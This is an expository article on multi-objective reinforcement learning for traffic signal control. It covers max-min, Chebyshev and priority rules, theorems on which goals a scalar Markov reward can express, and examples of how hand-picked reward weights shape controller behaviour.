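A *priority ordering* avoids choosing a number by ranking the objectives and using a lower one only to break ties on those above it. Ranking the side road first selects C, while ranking the main road first selects A and would do so even if the side road waited ten minutes. Measured waits almost never tie exactly, so the lower objective rarely affects the choice.

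Adding a threshold makes priorities more useful. The city could count all side-road waits below 75 seconds as equally good, and then compare the main road's waits. This selects B, as the daily limit did, and still ranks the plans when none meets the threshold, but the city again has to pick a number.

### The worst-off road

The max-min rule needs neither weights nor limits when all the objectives are in the same units. The longest waits are 90 seconds under A, 60 under B and 30 under C, so the rule selects C. A schedule with one day of A for every eight of C does slightly better if only the averages over days matter, with an average wait of 27.8 seconds on each road. C is still the best choice every day if the rule is applied to each day separately.

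Training a controller this way is harder than training it on a weighted sum, because in general only linear rules reduce to a fixed reward at each step. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by searching for weights instead. For any given weights, ordinary training can find the best weighted total. They prove that the max-min value equals this best total at the weights that make it worst. In the example, the best (smallest) total is 25 at w = 0.5 (from C) and 18 at w = 0.9 (from A). It is largest at w = 7/9, where it equals 27.8, the same value that the mixed schedule achieves.

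The weights alone do not determine the policy. At w = 7/9, A on its own also totals 27.8, although its side-road drivers wait 90 seconds. Park and colleagues therefore add a bonus for randomness, which steers training towards the mixture.

The method was tested on a simulated four-way junction with more traffic from the north and south. Each road was a separate objective, with a negative score proportional to its total waiting time. The worst-off road's return was −1,455 with this method and −2,397 with a controller trained on the average of the four roads. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west.

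Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, recast the search as a game. One player improves the policy for the current weights, while an opponent moves weight towards the objectives that are doing badly. In the simpler of their two algorithms, the weight on objective k changes according to

$$w_{t+1}(k)\;\propto\; w_t(k)^{\beta}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\beta)\,V_k}{\tau}\right)$$

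Here V_k is the current return on objective k, β (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the old weight carries over, and a larger τ spreads the weight more evenly. Returns are negative waiting times, so a road with long waits gains weight. Putting all the weight on the worst road at each step would make training jump from road to road. Because this rule changes the weights gradually, Byeon and colleagues can prove, for small problems, that the policy itself converges, not just the average of the policies tried during training.

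They compared several other algorithms with their more elaborate algorithm, which also favours objectives that tend to rise and fall with the worst one. The table gives the average return of the worst-off road or lane, where values closer to zero are better.

| Scenario | Trained on the average | Trained on each run's worst | 2024 max-min method | 2025 max-min method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 roads, even traffic | −2,774 | −1,838 | −1,681 | **−1,160** |
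| 4 roads, uneven traffic | −4,245 | −3,053 | −3,510 | **−2,696** |
| 16 lanes, uneven traffic | −27,499 | −17,792 | −23,663 | **−15,043** |

The new method also trained about three times as fast as the 2024 one, taking 120 minutes against 346 in the first scenario, and used about 5% as many network parameters. In both uneven scenarios, the 2024 method did worse than a method that optimises a different quantity, the average over runs of each run's worst result. Learning well evidently mattered more there than optimising exactly the right objective.

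The comparison between averaging and max-min calls for caution because the controllers trained on the average also used a different learning algorithm. In another of the 2024 tests, a program collected two types of object in a maze. Collecting everything was best on both objectives, so the two methods should have led to the same behaviour. Yet the program trained on the average collected 0.76 and 2.56 objects of the two types, against 0.96 and 2.88 for the max-min method. This gap must come from the learning algorithm rather than the rule for combining objectives.

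However, when Park and colleagues changed only the weights in their traffic method, fixing them at equal values, the gap between busy and quiet roads widened again, so the rule does have some effect of its own. A later experiment suggests that this effect may be small. In *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on the average of sixteen lanes with a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly. Its worst lane scored −20,434. The worst lane scored −19,700 with the 2025 max-min method, only 4% better, and −21,527 with the 2024 method, which was worse.

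That work mainly aimed to combine the max-min rule with limits. The controller had to protect the worst-off lane while keeping carbon dioxide emissions below 70,000 in the simulator's units. Its emissions were 69,147, and its worst lane scored −25,229, compared with −27,830 for a controller trained on the average with the same limit. The 2025 method, which had no limit, emitted 88,748. The limited controller emitted 22% less than that, but its worst lane's waiting was 28% longer. Part of the difference may again come from the algorithms.

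Emissions entered as a limit because the max-min rule can only compare quantities on a common scale. Putting a lane's waiting time and a tonne of carbon dioxide on the same scale would require weights again. The rule can also be very wasteful. It would select C over a plan with waits of 5 and 31 seconds, making the main road wait 25 seconds longer to shorten the longest wait by one second.

Smoother rules, such as the alpha-fair family, avoid this waste but make training harder in another way. The weight they give to a small gain on each objective depends on average returns, which the controller can only estimate. With α = 1, the alpha-fair weight is one divided by the current return. If the true return is 2 and the estimates are 1 or 3 with equal probability, the estimates are right on average, but the resulting weights, 1 and 1/3, average 2/3 instead of 1/2.

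*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that this bias makes existing policy-gradient methods need about sixteen times as much data to halve the error, compared with four times in ordinary reinforcement learning. Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this to four times by combining estimates from small and large samples or, if the rule is smooth enough, by using a standard algorithm. Their guarantees do not cover the max-min rule, which changes abruptly when a different road becomes the worst off.

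### Distance from an ideal

*Chebyshev scalarisation* measures how far each plan falls short of an ideal point made up of the best value found for each objective. In the example the ideal is (10, 20), which no plan achieves. A falls short by 0 and 70 seconds, B by 10 and 40, and C by 20 and 0. The rule multiplies each shortfall by a weight and takes the larger result as the plan's score, and the lowest score wins. With a weight of 0.8 on the main road and 0.2 on the side road, A scores 14, B scores 8 and C scores 16, so B wins, as it does for any main-road weight between 2/3 and 7/8.

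The method is attractive because suitable weights exist for every Pareto-optimal plan, supported or not, but finding those weights and learning the corresponding policy are separate problems. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared methods on a standard test in which a submarine searches for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but each step carries a penalty. The test has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and its trade-off curve bends so that weighted sums miss some of them, as in the example with B. Shah and Jeewa trained a controller for each of eleven weightings, then repeated the whole experiment ten times.

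The weighted sum ended with only the two extreme solutions out of ten, as the geometry predicts. Chebyshev scalarisation found others during training but ended with only three. It probably lost the others because the algorithm applies the Chebyshev formula separately in each state, while the largest shortfall of a whole trip depends on what happened earlier in the trip. *Pareto Q-learning*, which learns many trade-offs at once instead of combining the objectives, found nine.

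The second test was a maze with three types of object to collect. The weighted sum found more solutions there than Chebyshev scalarisation did (12 against 9 in the paper's table, 14 against 11 in its text). The maze was too large for Pareto Q-learning, which has to store results for every state and action. The choice of method therefore depends on the shape of the trade-off curve, which designers seldom know in advance. These are small test problems with one controller, and a road network would have far more states than the maze.

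Newer algorithms may learn Chebyshev scores more reliably. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use these scores to search systematically for policies that no small change can improve on every objective at once. They also aim to guarantee a limit on how much data the search needs.

### Leaving the choice until later

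A designer can also compute several policies and let somebody choose one later, once the options are known. Rădulescu and colleagues call such a collection a *coverage set* if it contains a best policy for every rule the user might have. If the city will use a weighted sum but has not settled the weights, A and C are enough. They are also enough for any rule about long-run averages, as long as the city is willing to alternate between them. If the city might use a daily limit, the set must include B.

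This suits cases where the trade-off will change, for example with market prices, or where people recognise a good compromise only when they see it. The designer can also restrict the options to acceptable ones. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn a set of policies that are all fair but suit users with different preferences.

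The computation needed to try different weights grows quickly with the number of objectives. Weights in steps of 0.1 give eleven combinations for two objectives but about 3.3 million for the sixteen lanes of the simulated junction. Shah and Jeewa trained with 64 combinations in the maze, and most led to no solution or to one that another combination had already produced. Networks add to the problem because five junctions with three plans each have 243 joint plans, too many to compare by eye.

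Rădulescu (2024), in *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System*, notes that agents who share a reward but value its parts differently must first agree on how to choose a solution from the set. If each instead applies its own non-linear rule to the average returns, there may be no stable outcome, meaning that under every joint policy at least one agent would gain by changing its behaviour.

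## What a per-step scalar reward can and cannot rank

Training a controller on a weighted sum takes only a fixed reward at each step, while training on the max-min rule took changing weights and a bonus for randomness. Researchers have proved that no fixed per-step reward can replace the max-min rule or several other rules. The proofs make assumptions about what the reward may take into account and how much of the ranking it has to reproduce, so they apply to a real junction only if those assumptions hold there.

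### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is about goals. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a broader claim in *Reward is enough*, that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. Silver and colleagues argue, in a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote, that one number suffices because a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

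Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, since a single reward is just a vector with one entry. They add that a controller that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas one that has only received a total has no basis for adapting. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a scalar cannot produce a particular ranking. A vector of rewards also cannot rank policies without a rule for comparing vectors. Their strongest point is that some of these rules, such as strict priorities, have no scalar equivalent. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning a separate reward for each objective, cites a growing body of work that contests whether a scalar is sufficient.

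The case against scalar rewards can be stated as an argument with five premises:

- People can rank any two policies, if only as equal.
- The ranking depends only on each policy's expected return on each objective.
- No weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking.
- The reward depends only on the current state and action, and training maximises its expected discounted sum.
- The reward has to reproduce the whole ranking, not just pick out the best policy.

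If all five hold, no scalar reward will do. The conclusion is a theorem, so the disagreement is about the premises.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. A reward expresses a task if its returns separate the acceptable policies from the rest, or order the policies or trajectories as the task requires. For each kind, the paper gives examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express.

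One of their examples carries over easily to a junction. Suppose mornings and evenings alternate whatever the signal does, and in each the signal favours either the main road (M) or the side road (S). The city accepts the plans MS and SM, which favour each road once a day, and rejects MM and SS. With a Markov reward, favouring the main road in the morning earns the same amount whatever happens in the evening. Every plan's return is therefore a morning part plus an evening part, and

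$$R(MS)+R(SM)=R(MM)+R(SS)$$

because each side contains the same four parts. The two acceptable plans cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones.

Another of their examples, which matters less, requires a reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state that never occurs. Bowling and colleagues object that the policies lead to identical outcomes, so there is no reason to prefer either.

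Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. But few people would have a randomly drawn goal, so the experiment cannot show how often real goals lack a suitable reward.

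Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists in a given environment and, if so, constructs it. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. A city may therefore be unable to find a single reward that works for all its junctions, even if each junction has a suitable reward of its own.

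Skalse and Abate describe a natural class of goals with this problem, those that concern what remains possible and not just what happens. For example, a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. In any one warehouse, a designer can list the positions from which the robot can't return and penalise them. The list changes with the layout, so no single reward expresses the goal in every warehouse.

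### Why only weighted sums work

Skalse and Abate's main theorem covers every rule that ranks policies by their expected returns J₁ to J_k on k objectives. If some scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum

$$J(\pi)=w_1J_1(\pi)+w_2J_2(\pi)+\cdots+w_kJ_k(\pi)$$

for some fixed weights. A designer who looks beyond weighted sums for a more ingenious Markov reward will therefore not find one that expresses any additional rule of this kind.

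The proof again uses the discounted time a policy spends on each action in each state. The return on each objective is a linear function of these times, and so is the return from the proposed scalar reward. The rule must rank two policies equally if they have the same return on every objective, so their scalar returns must also be equal. The scalar return is therefore a linear function that cannot change while the objectives' returns stay fixed, which makes it a linear combination of those returns.

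Most of the alternatives to weighted sums therefore have no scalar Markov reward, except in special cases.

| Rule | When a scalar Markov reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Max-min | The same objective has the lowest return under every policy |
| Strict priority | All objectives that policies can affect rank policies identically or in exactly reverse order |
| Most thresholds met | The choice of policy makes no difference to which thresholds are met |
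| Second objective, once the first meets a threshold | The objectives rank policies identically, or the threshold is too low or too high to affect the ranking |

Under the exception for max-min, a reward of minus the side road's waiting time would be enough if the side road waited longest under every policy. Side roads often do wait longest, but a policy that gave the side road a permanent green would make the main road wait longest instead, so the exception does not apply.

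A direct proof for the max-min rule is much shorter. Suppose one policy has expected returns of (10, 0) on two objectives and another has (0, 10). Choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected returns of (5, 5).

1. Under any scalar reward, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the two policies' returns.
2. An average cannot be higher than both of the numbers it averages.
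3. The max-min rule scores the two policies 0 and 0 and the coin toss 5, so it ranks the coin toss above both.

The problem remains even if only memoryless policies are allowed, because at least one of them, which randomises at each step, has the same expected returns as the coin toss.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate compare their result to one that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) states a version of Harsanyi's theorem for policies. This version assumes that each person's preferences, and the group's, satisfy the classical axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, with the same weights in every state and for every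 policy.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes and considers every probability distribution over them. A junction that runs indefinitely has infinitely many possible trajectories, and its controller can produce only some distributions over them. The theorem about rewards therefore does not follow directly from Harsanyi's, and Skalse and Abate had to prove that the conclusion still holds.

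Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorem supports adding up utilities. Someone who accepts its conditions could say that the coin-toss example exposes a fault in the max-min rule, not in scalar rewards. The mathematics shows only that the max-min rule and scalar rewards are incompatible.

Harsanyi's theorem also leaves room for fairness, because its weighted sum adds up utilities rather than minutes of delay. If a driver's utility falls with the square of their total delay, the sum already counts one long wait more heavily than several short ones. However, a Markov reward cannot square a driver's total delay unless the state includes how long the driver has already waited.

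### Rankings and best policies

Proofs about rankings are of little help in determining which single policy a reward can make optimal. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the state, Skalse and Abate give a reward that makes it the only optimal policy. The controller receives 0 for taking the policy's action and −1 for taking any other. A city that wanted only one particular plan could use this reward, whether that plan was MS or a compromise that no weighted sum selects. None of the theorems above shows that a scalar reward must lead to a bad traffic plan.

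This reply is of limited use to a designer, because writing such a reward requires already knowing the right action in every state, which would make training unnecessary. The reward also penalises every departure from the plan equally, whether it makes one car wait another second or blocks the junction. If training ends before the controller has learned the exact plan, the remaining mistakes may therefore be serious.

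The reply also doesn't cover cases where the best policy is random. If the only policies available have returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) or are mixtures of the two, the even mixture is best under max-min. No scalar reward makes it the only best policy, since one of the two original policies always scores at least as high. The problem here affects the optimum as well as the ranking. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) makes the same point about goals with limits on averages. Sometimes only a random policy is optimal for such a goal, but a scalar reward always has a deterministic optimum.

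A scalar reward might also be good enough without reproducing the ranking exactly. Skalse and Abate leave open how much can be lost by approximating a multi-objective goal with one. The loss can be substantial in the coin-toss example. With equal weights, all three policies tie, and if the first policy improves slightly, to (10, 1), it beats the even split.

### Adding memory to the state

These results about Markov rewards assume a fixed description of the state. The designer can add a running count of greens to the state, as in the example of the junction with four greens, and then give a single reward at the end of the day, equal to the smaller of the two approaches' totals. If every day has the same length, discounting shrinks all the final rewards by the same factor, so it does not affect the ranking.

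A controller trained this way maximises the *expected minimum*, which is the smaller of the two approaches' totals for each day, averaged over days. The max-min rule in the proof above instead uses the *minimum of expected totals*, which is the smaller of the two approaches' average daily totals. Much of the research on multiple objectives leads to the second calculation. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), for example, defines a policy's value as its vector of expected returns, so a rule applied to that vector compares averages.

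The two calculations can give different results. For example, one policy gives the approaches either (10, 0) or (0, 10), chosen by a coin toss each morning, while another always gives them (4, 4).

| Policy | Expected minimum | Minimum of expected totals |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 0 | **5** |
| Always (4, 4) | **4** | 4 |

A scalar reward cannot reproduce the second column, even if it depends on the complete record of the day. It would have to score a guaranteed (10, 0) and a guaranteed (0, 10) below a guaranteed (4, 4), because their smaller total is 0 and that of (4, 4) is 4. The coin toss earns the average of the scores for (10, 0) and (0, 10), so it would also rank below (4, 4), whereas the minimum of expected totals ranks it above.

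The gap narrows if the city measures totals over a longer period, because good and bad days tend to cancel when the coin is tossed anew each morning. Over 100 days, the smaller of the two accumulated totals averages about 460 under the coin toss, against 400 under the steady policy. The coin toss has the higher average once the period reaches sixteen days. A reward based on a month's totals would therefore rank these two policies in the same order as the minimum of expected totals, but it still could not reproduce that rule for every pair of policies.

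Memory also allows a reward to express attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories identically, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer therefore cannot turn a return into its logarithm, or penalise its square, by choosing a different Markov reward. This contradicts the claim in *Reward is enough* about attitudes to risk, at least while the state stays the same. If the state records how long each driver has waited, the penalty can be 1 for the first minute, 3 for the second and 5 for the third, which add up to the square of the total wait. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point to recent work that keeps a similar running record to express goals such as holding a total within a range.

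This remedy enlarges the state. Recording two totals at 100 levels each multiplies the number of states by 10,000, and recording one total for each of sixteen lanes multiplies it by 10³². Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on general histories are a reasonable target for learning. Designers can record the totals more coarsely, but the reward then only approximates the intended score.

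### Which axiom a fairness judgement breaks

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent preferences between probability distributions over histories if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

- *Completeness*: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
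- *Independence*: replacing part of both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor.

The last axiom is what makes the reward Markov. Together with the others it implies that the utility u of a step t followed by a history h is

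$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The discount factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, may vary from step to step but cannot depend on what follows.

The expected minimum satisfies the first four axioms, because it is the average of a score for each outcome, but it breaks the fifth. Suppose a junction has one green left to give, and the city prefers to give it to whichever of approaches A and B did not get the previous one. The city's preference then reverses depending on which approach went first, whereas multiplying a preference by a positive factor can weaken it but cannot reverse it. The city that wants to favour a different road in the evening than in the morning breaks the axiom in the same way. In both cases, recording the earlier choice in the state solves the problem.

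Ranking by the minimum of expected totals violates independence. It ranks a certain (4, 4) above a certain (10, 0). But if a coin toss keeps each outcome on heads and replaces it with (0, 10) on tails, the expected totals become (2, 7) and (5, 5), and the ranking reverses. Adding memory doesn't help, because the reversal comes from how the rule treats chance, not from missing information about the past.

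Limits on averages have the same defect. Under the earlier limit of 75 seconds on the side road's average wait, the city must prefer timing plan C to timing plan A, under which that wait is 90 seconds. But a coin toss between the two plans meets the limit and is better for the main road than using plan C every day, so the city prefers the coin toss to plan C. Mixing each option equally with plan C has therefore reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can also violate continuity.

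Hamidi and Deacon apply these axioms to animals. They accept that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis, and that a reward can handle changing priorities if the state includes whatever changes them. They object that drives with lethal limits work as constraints, as when an animal gathers food while keeping risk within a survival budget. This objection is convincing for a budget on average risk but less so for the lethal limit itself, because an animal dies from what happens to it on a particular day, and a score attached to each outcome can penalise that death directly.

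It is harder to settle whether a fairness judgement should satisfy independence. Under this axiom, what could have happened is irrelevant once something else has happened. Pitis doubts that people judge trajectories this way, since they often consider what could have happened. For example, drivers on two side streets might accept a fair lottery for extra green time, even though one street will lose, because the lottery gives both streets the same chance and a deliberate choice by the city would not.

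On the other hand, the losing street's drivers wait just as long after a fair lottery as after a deliberate choice. A city that ranks policies by the minimum of expected totals would also have trouble sticking to the lottery's result. It prefers the lottery to a certain (4, 4) before the toss, but if the coin gives (10, 0), it would then rather switch to (4, 4) if it still could.

For traffic signals, the case for judging actual totals seems stronger. Complaints about ramp meters in Minneapolis–St Paul concerned long and unpredictable waits, not unequal chances of waiting. Judging actual waits does not rule out a scalar reward, though the reward may need memory. The proof that no scalar reward is adequate, however much memory it has, applies to people who care about expected shares or chances for their own sake.

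The test also depends on how preferences between outcomes translate into preferences between policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, people always prefer the distribution of histories it has produced. Abel and Ho call this one natural choice among several, so a different definition might change which policies a scalar reward can rank.

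### Objectives with different time preferences

Even a weighted sum can fail to have a Markov reward if its objectives have different discount factors. Pitis gives the example of somebody who can either work or play each day. Playing is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so its value fades quickly. Working is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two objectives gives these values:

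| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. From today's point of view, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27. When tomorrow comes, however, playing is again worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so the person puts off work once more and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

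Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each objective satisfies the axioms of expected utility and is consistent over time, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences held tomorrow. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no combined preference can meet both conditions, respect every objective and remain indifferent whenever all the objectives are. *Reward is enough* is therefore too optimistic about trade-offs over time if the reward has to be Markov in the original state.

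Memory again solves the problem, but much less of it is needed. Pitis adds to the state one number per objective, which can track that objective's remaining weight. After a day, the weight on playing has fallen to 0.5 and the weight on working to 0.9, so a controller that stores these weights chooses to work. Traffic engineers can avoid the problem by using the same discount factor for every objective. This would be harder if one objective were today's queues and another were wear on the road surface over many years.

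### Vector rewards and other ways of adding up

Designers can express more tasks with several rewards than with one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2022) uses a reward with several entries and accepts a policy if its expected return on each entry is above a fixed minimum. Such minimums can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one.

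Two entries are enough for the city that wants to favour each road once a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted time is 10 periods, and Miura's bounds in effect require the side road to be favoured for between 2 and 8 of them. The plans MS and SM favour it for about 5, while MM favours it for 0 and SS for 10. But in general, the construction may need as many entries as there are unacceptable policies, and a controller with ten states and four phases has more than a million deterministic policies.

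The restriction to deterministic policies also matters. Suppose a controller tosses a coin once and then follows either MM or SS forever. The city rejects both plans, yet the controller favours the side road for 5 periods on average and meets both bounds. No other bounds on expected returns would help, because tossing a coin between MM and SS gives the same expected time on each action as tossing a coin between MS and SM, so every expected return is the same.

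*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scalar reward at each step but replaces the discounted sum with other summaries, such as the minimum, maximum, mean or variance. The method works for summaries that a program can compute one reward at a time, starting from the end of the trajectory. For a discounted sum, the program adds the current reward to the discounted value of what follows. For a minimum, it takes the smaller of the current reward and the minimum of the later rewards. For a mean, it tracks the number of rewards and their sum, then divides at the end. Standard training algorithms need only modest changes to use these calculations.

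This suits qualities that depend on the worst moment of a trip, such as the sharpest jolt or a robot's closest approach to a person. It does not solve the two-approach junction problem, because the best next green still depends on which approach has received fewer greens so far. Whether the average or the minimum is taken first also matters again when outcomes are uncertain. If the first reward is 5 and the next is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the expected minimum is 2.5, but the minimum of the expected rewards is 5. Tang and colleagues leave a full study of this difference to later work.

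Their experiments show that the choice of summary can change behaviour considerably. In a simulated moon landing, a controller trained on the minimum reward descended cautiously, while one trained on the maximum fired its engines aggressively and risked a hard landing. A controller trained on the sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the mission ended, because both successful and failed landings produce extreme rewards. In a test on investment portfolios, the method directly optimised the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Its average ratio over five runs was 1.12, against 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods, but the results varied so much between runs that the ranges overlap.

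## Hand-written rewards in traffic and robot control

Even when a suitable scalar reward is known to exist, a designer may be unable to write it down. Most rewards for traffic signals and robots are sums of a few measured quantities, with weights an engineer picked. When training on such a sum leads to bad behaviour, the cause may be the weights, the choice of quantities or the training itself. Any of these problems would still affect a city that uses the system, but none would show that scalar rewards are inadequate in principle.

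### What designers write

In *Integrating Independent and Centralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Network Optimization*, Zhang, Yang and Zha (2019) gave each signal a six-term reward for every five-second interval.

| Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Vehicles queuing on each incoming lane | −0.5 |
| Average waiting time on each lane, in minutes | −0.5 |
| Delay on each lane, from 0 (full speed) to 1 (stationary) | −0.5 |
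| Vehicles that brake sharply | −0.25 |
| Changes of the light | −1 |
| Vehicles that pass the junction | +1 |

The first three terms have equal weights, but their units give them very different influence. At any moment, ten stationary vehicles that have waited a minute on one lane reduce the reward by 5 through the queue term and by only 0.5 through each of the other two. If the designers had measured waiting in seconds, the waiting term would have reduced the reward by 30 and far outweighed the rest.

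The weights also set trade-offs that the designers may not have intended. One vehicle passing the junction offsets four that brake sharply, defined as losing more than 4.5 metres per second of speed within a second. Other things being equal, a signal that lets eleven vehicles through and makes three brake sharply therefore scores higher than one that lets ten through with no sharp braking. Zhang, Yang and Zha describe the terms as intuitive measures of good and bad traffic, and judge their controllers by the total reward and its components. This evaluation shows how well each algorithm maximises the reward, but not whether drivers would accept the trade-offs.

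A more recent reward has three terms. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition*, use

$$r=-0.7\,\min\!\left(\frac{w}{200},1\right)+0.2\,\min\!\left(\frac{v}{20},1\right)-0.1\,\min\!\left(\frac{f}{100},1\right)$$

where w is the waiting time in seconds, v the average speed in metres per second and f the fuel consumption in millilitres. Dividing each quantity by a typical maximum puts them on a common scale, but the maximum then acts as a second weight. The paper's text gives the maxima for speed and fuel as 15 and 50, while its formula uses 20 and 100. By the formula, a second of waiting is worth 3.5 millilitres of fuel, and by the text it is worth 1.75. The caps matter too, because once waiting exceeds 200 seconds, the waiting term gives the controller no reason to prevent more of it.

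Deng and colleagues say only that the weights reflect the relative importance of each objective. Their experiments compare training algorithms and ways of dividing the road into cells, but not different weights, so they provide no evidence that a weight of 0.7 is better than 0.5.

Small details in a definition can also change what a reward encourages. *Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes total waiting time in a weighted sum, and counts each vehicle's wait from its most recent stop. If the controller receives this term every second, a car that stands still for 60 seconds adds 1 + 2 + ... + 60 = 1,830 to the penalty, while a car that stops twice for 30 seconds adds only 930. The term penalises long waits disproportionately, much as squaring delays does, but it also lets the controller nearly halve the penalty by moving the queue forward a few metres halfway through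 the wait, which may not reduce drivers' discomfort by as much.

Other terms exist mainly to help training. The reward in *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (2024) starts from the average delay of all vehicles. It subtracts a large number if a side-street queue exceeds a threshold, or if the signal ends a green while that approach still has a long queue. The first penalty looks like a fairness rule, but the designers added both to speed up training. When they trained with and without the penalties, they found that the penalties made training considerably faster and hardly changed the final model. Most weights are less well justified, though this justification concerns learning speed rather than what people want.

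### Checking a reward on pairs of trips

Rewards for robot navigation often combine a bonus for arriving, a large penalty for a collision and a smaller discomfort penalty for coming too close to somebody. For example, a warehouse robot might receive 10 for reaching its destination, −20 for a collision that ends the trip, and −1 for each second it spends within half a metre of a person.

These numbers are less cautious than they look. Without discounting, a trip with collision probability p and no crowding has an expected return of 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, while standing still earns 0, so setting out is better whenever the risk of a collision is below one in three. Even a trip that spends nine seconds right next to somebody has a higher return than standing still.

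*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for self-driving car rewards and reports flaws in nearly every published reward it examines. In one check, a designer ranks a few trajectories, such as a safe arrival, a crash and a car that never sets off, and sees whether their returns come out in the same order. The designer can then calculate the crash risk at which driving and staying put score equally. This turns abstract weights into an accident rate, which is much easier to judge.

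For the warehouse robot, a designer who would accept at most one collision in a thousand trips needs a penalty of about 10,000, not 20. A penalty this large and rare makes returns vary widely between trips, which can slow learning. Designers may therefore have a practical reason to set a smaller penalty than they think is right.

In this check, as in the proposal of Dai and colleagues, people compare behaviours instead of choosing weights. But here the designer keeps the hand-written reward and uses the comparisons to correct it. A reward that fails the check might need only one number changed.

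### How much the weights matter

In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), Zheng, Zang and colleagues complained that small differences in reward weights could lead to dramatically different results, and that there was no principled way to choose the weights. In their example, which combined queue length and waiting time, different weightings produced very different travel times, even though both measures are correlated with travel time.

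Haris and Roncoli (2026), in *Efficient MILP-based Urban Network Traffic Control in Mixed Autonomy*, examined the weights more systematically. They simulated a grid of 16 junctions used by human-driven and automated vehicles. Their controller uses a traffic model to plan signal timings and routes a few cycles ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again, rather than learning from experience. Its objective is still a weighted sum, and they set the four adjustable weights by trial and error. They then varied one weight at a time, averaging five simulations for each setting.

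| What the weight applies to | Approximate delay (seconds per km) |
|---|---|
| Queues of human-driven vehicles | 140 at a weight of 0.1, 110 above 10 |
| Distance automated vehicles still have to travel | 95 from 1 to 100, worse above |
| Large queues at the end of the planning period | Lowest, at 95, near a weight of 100 |
| Changes in green time between cycles | 135 near a weight of 0.1, better on both sides |

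For comparison, the delay was 141 seconds per kilometre with fixed signal timings and 98 with the tuned controller planning three cycles ahead. One badly chosen weight could therefore cancel almost all of the controller's benefit.

One weight could vary a hundredfold with little effect, while another gave the worst results at an intermediate value. An engineer who tunes the second weight in small steps could get stuck on the wrong side of that value. Changing one weight at a time also can't show how the weights interact, and with five values per weight there would be 625 combinations to test.

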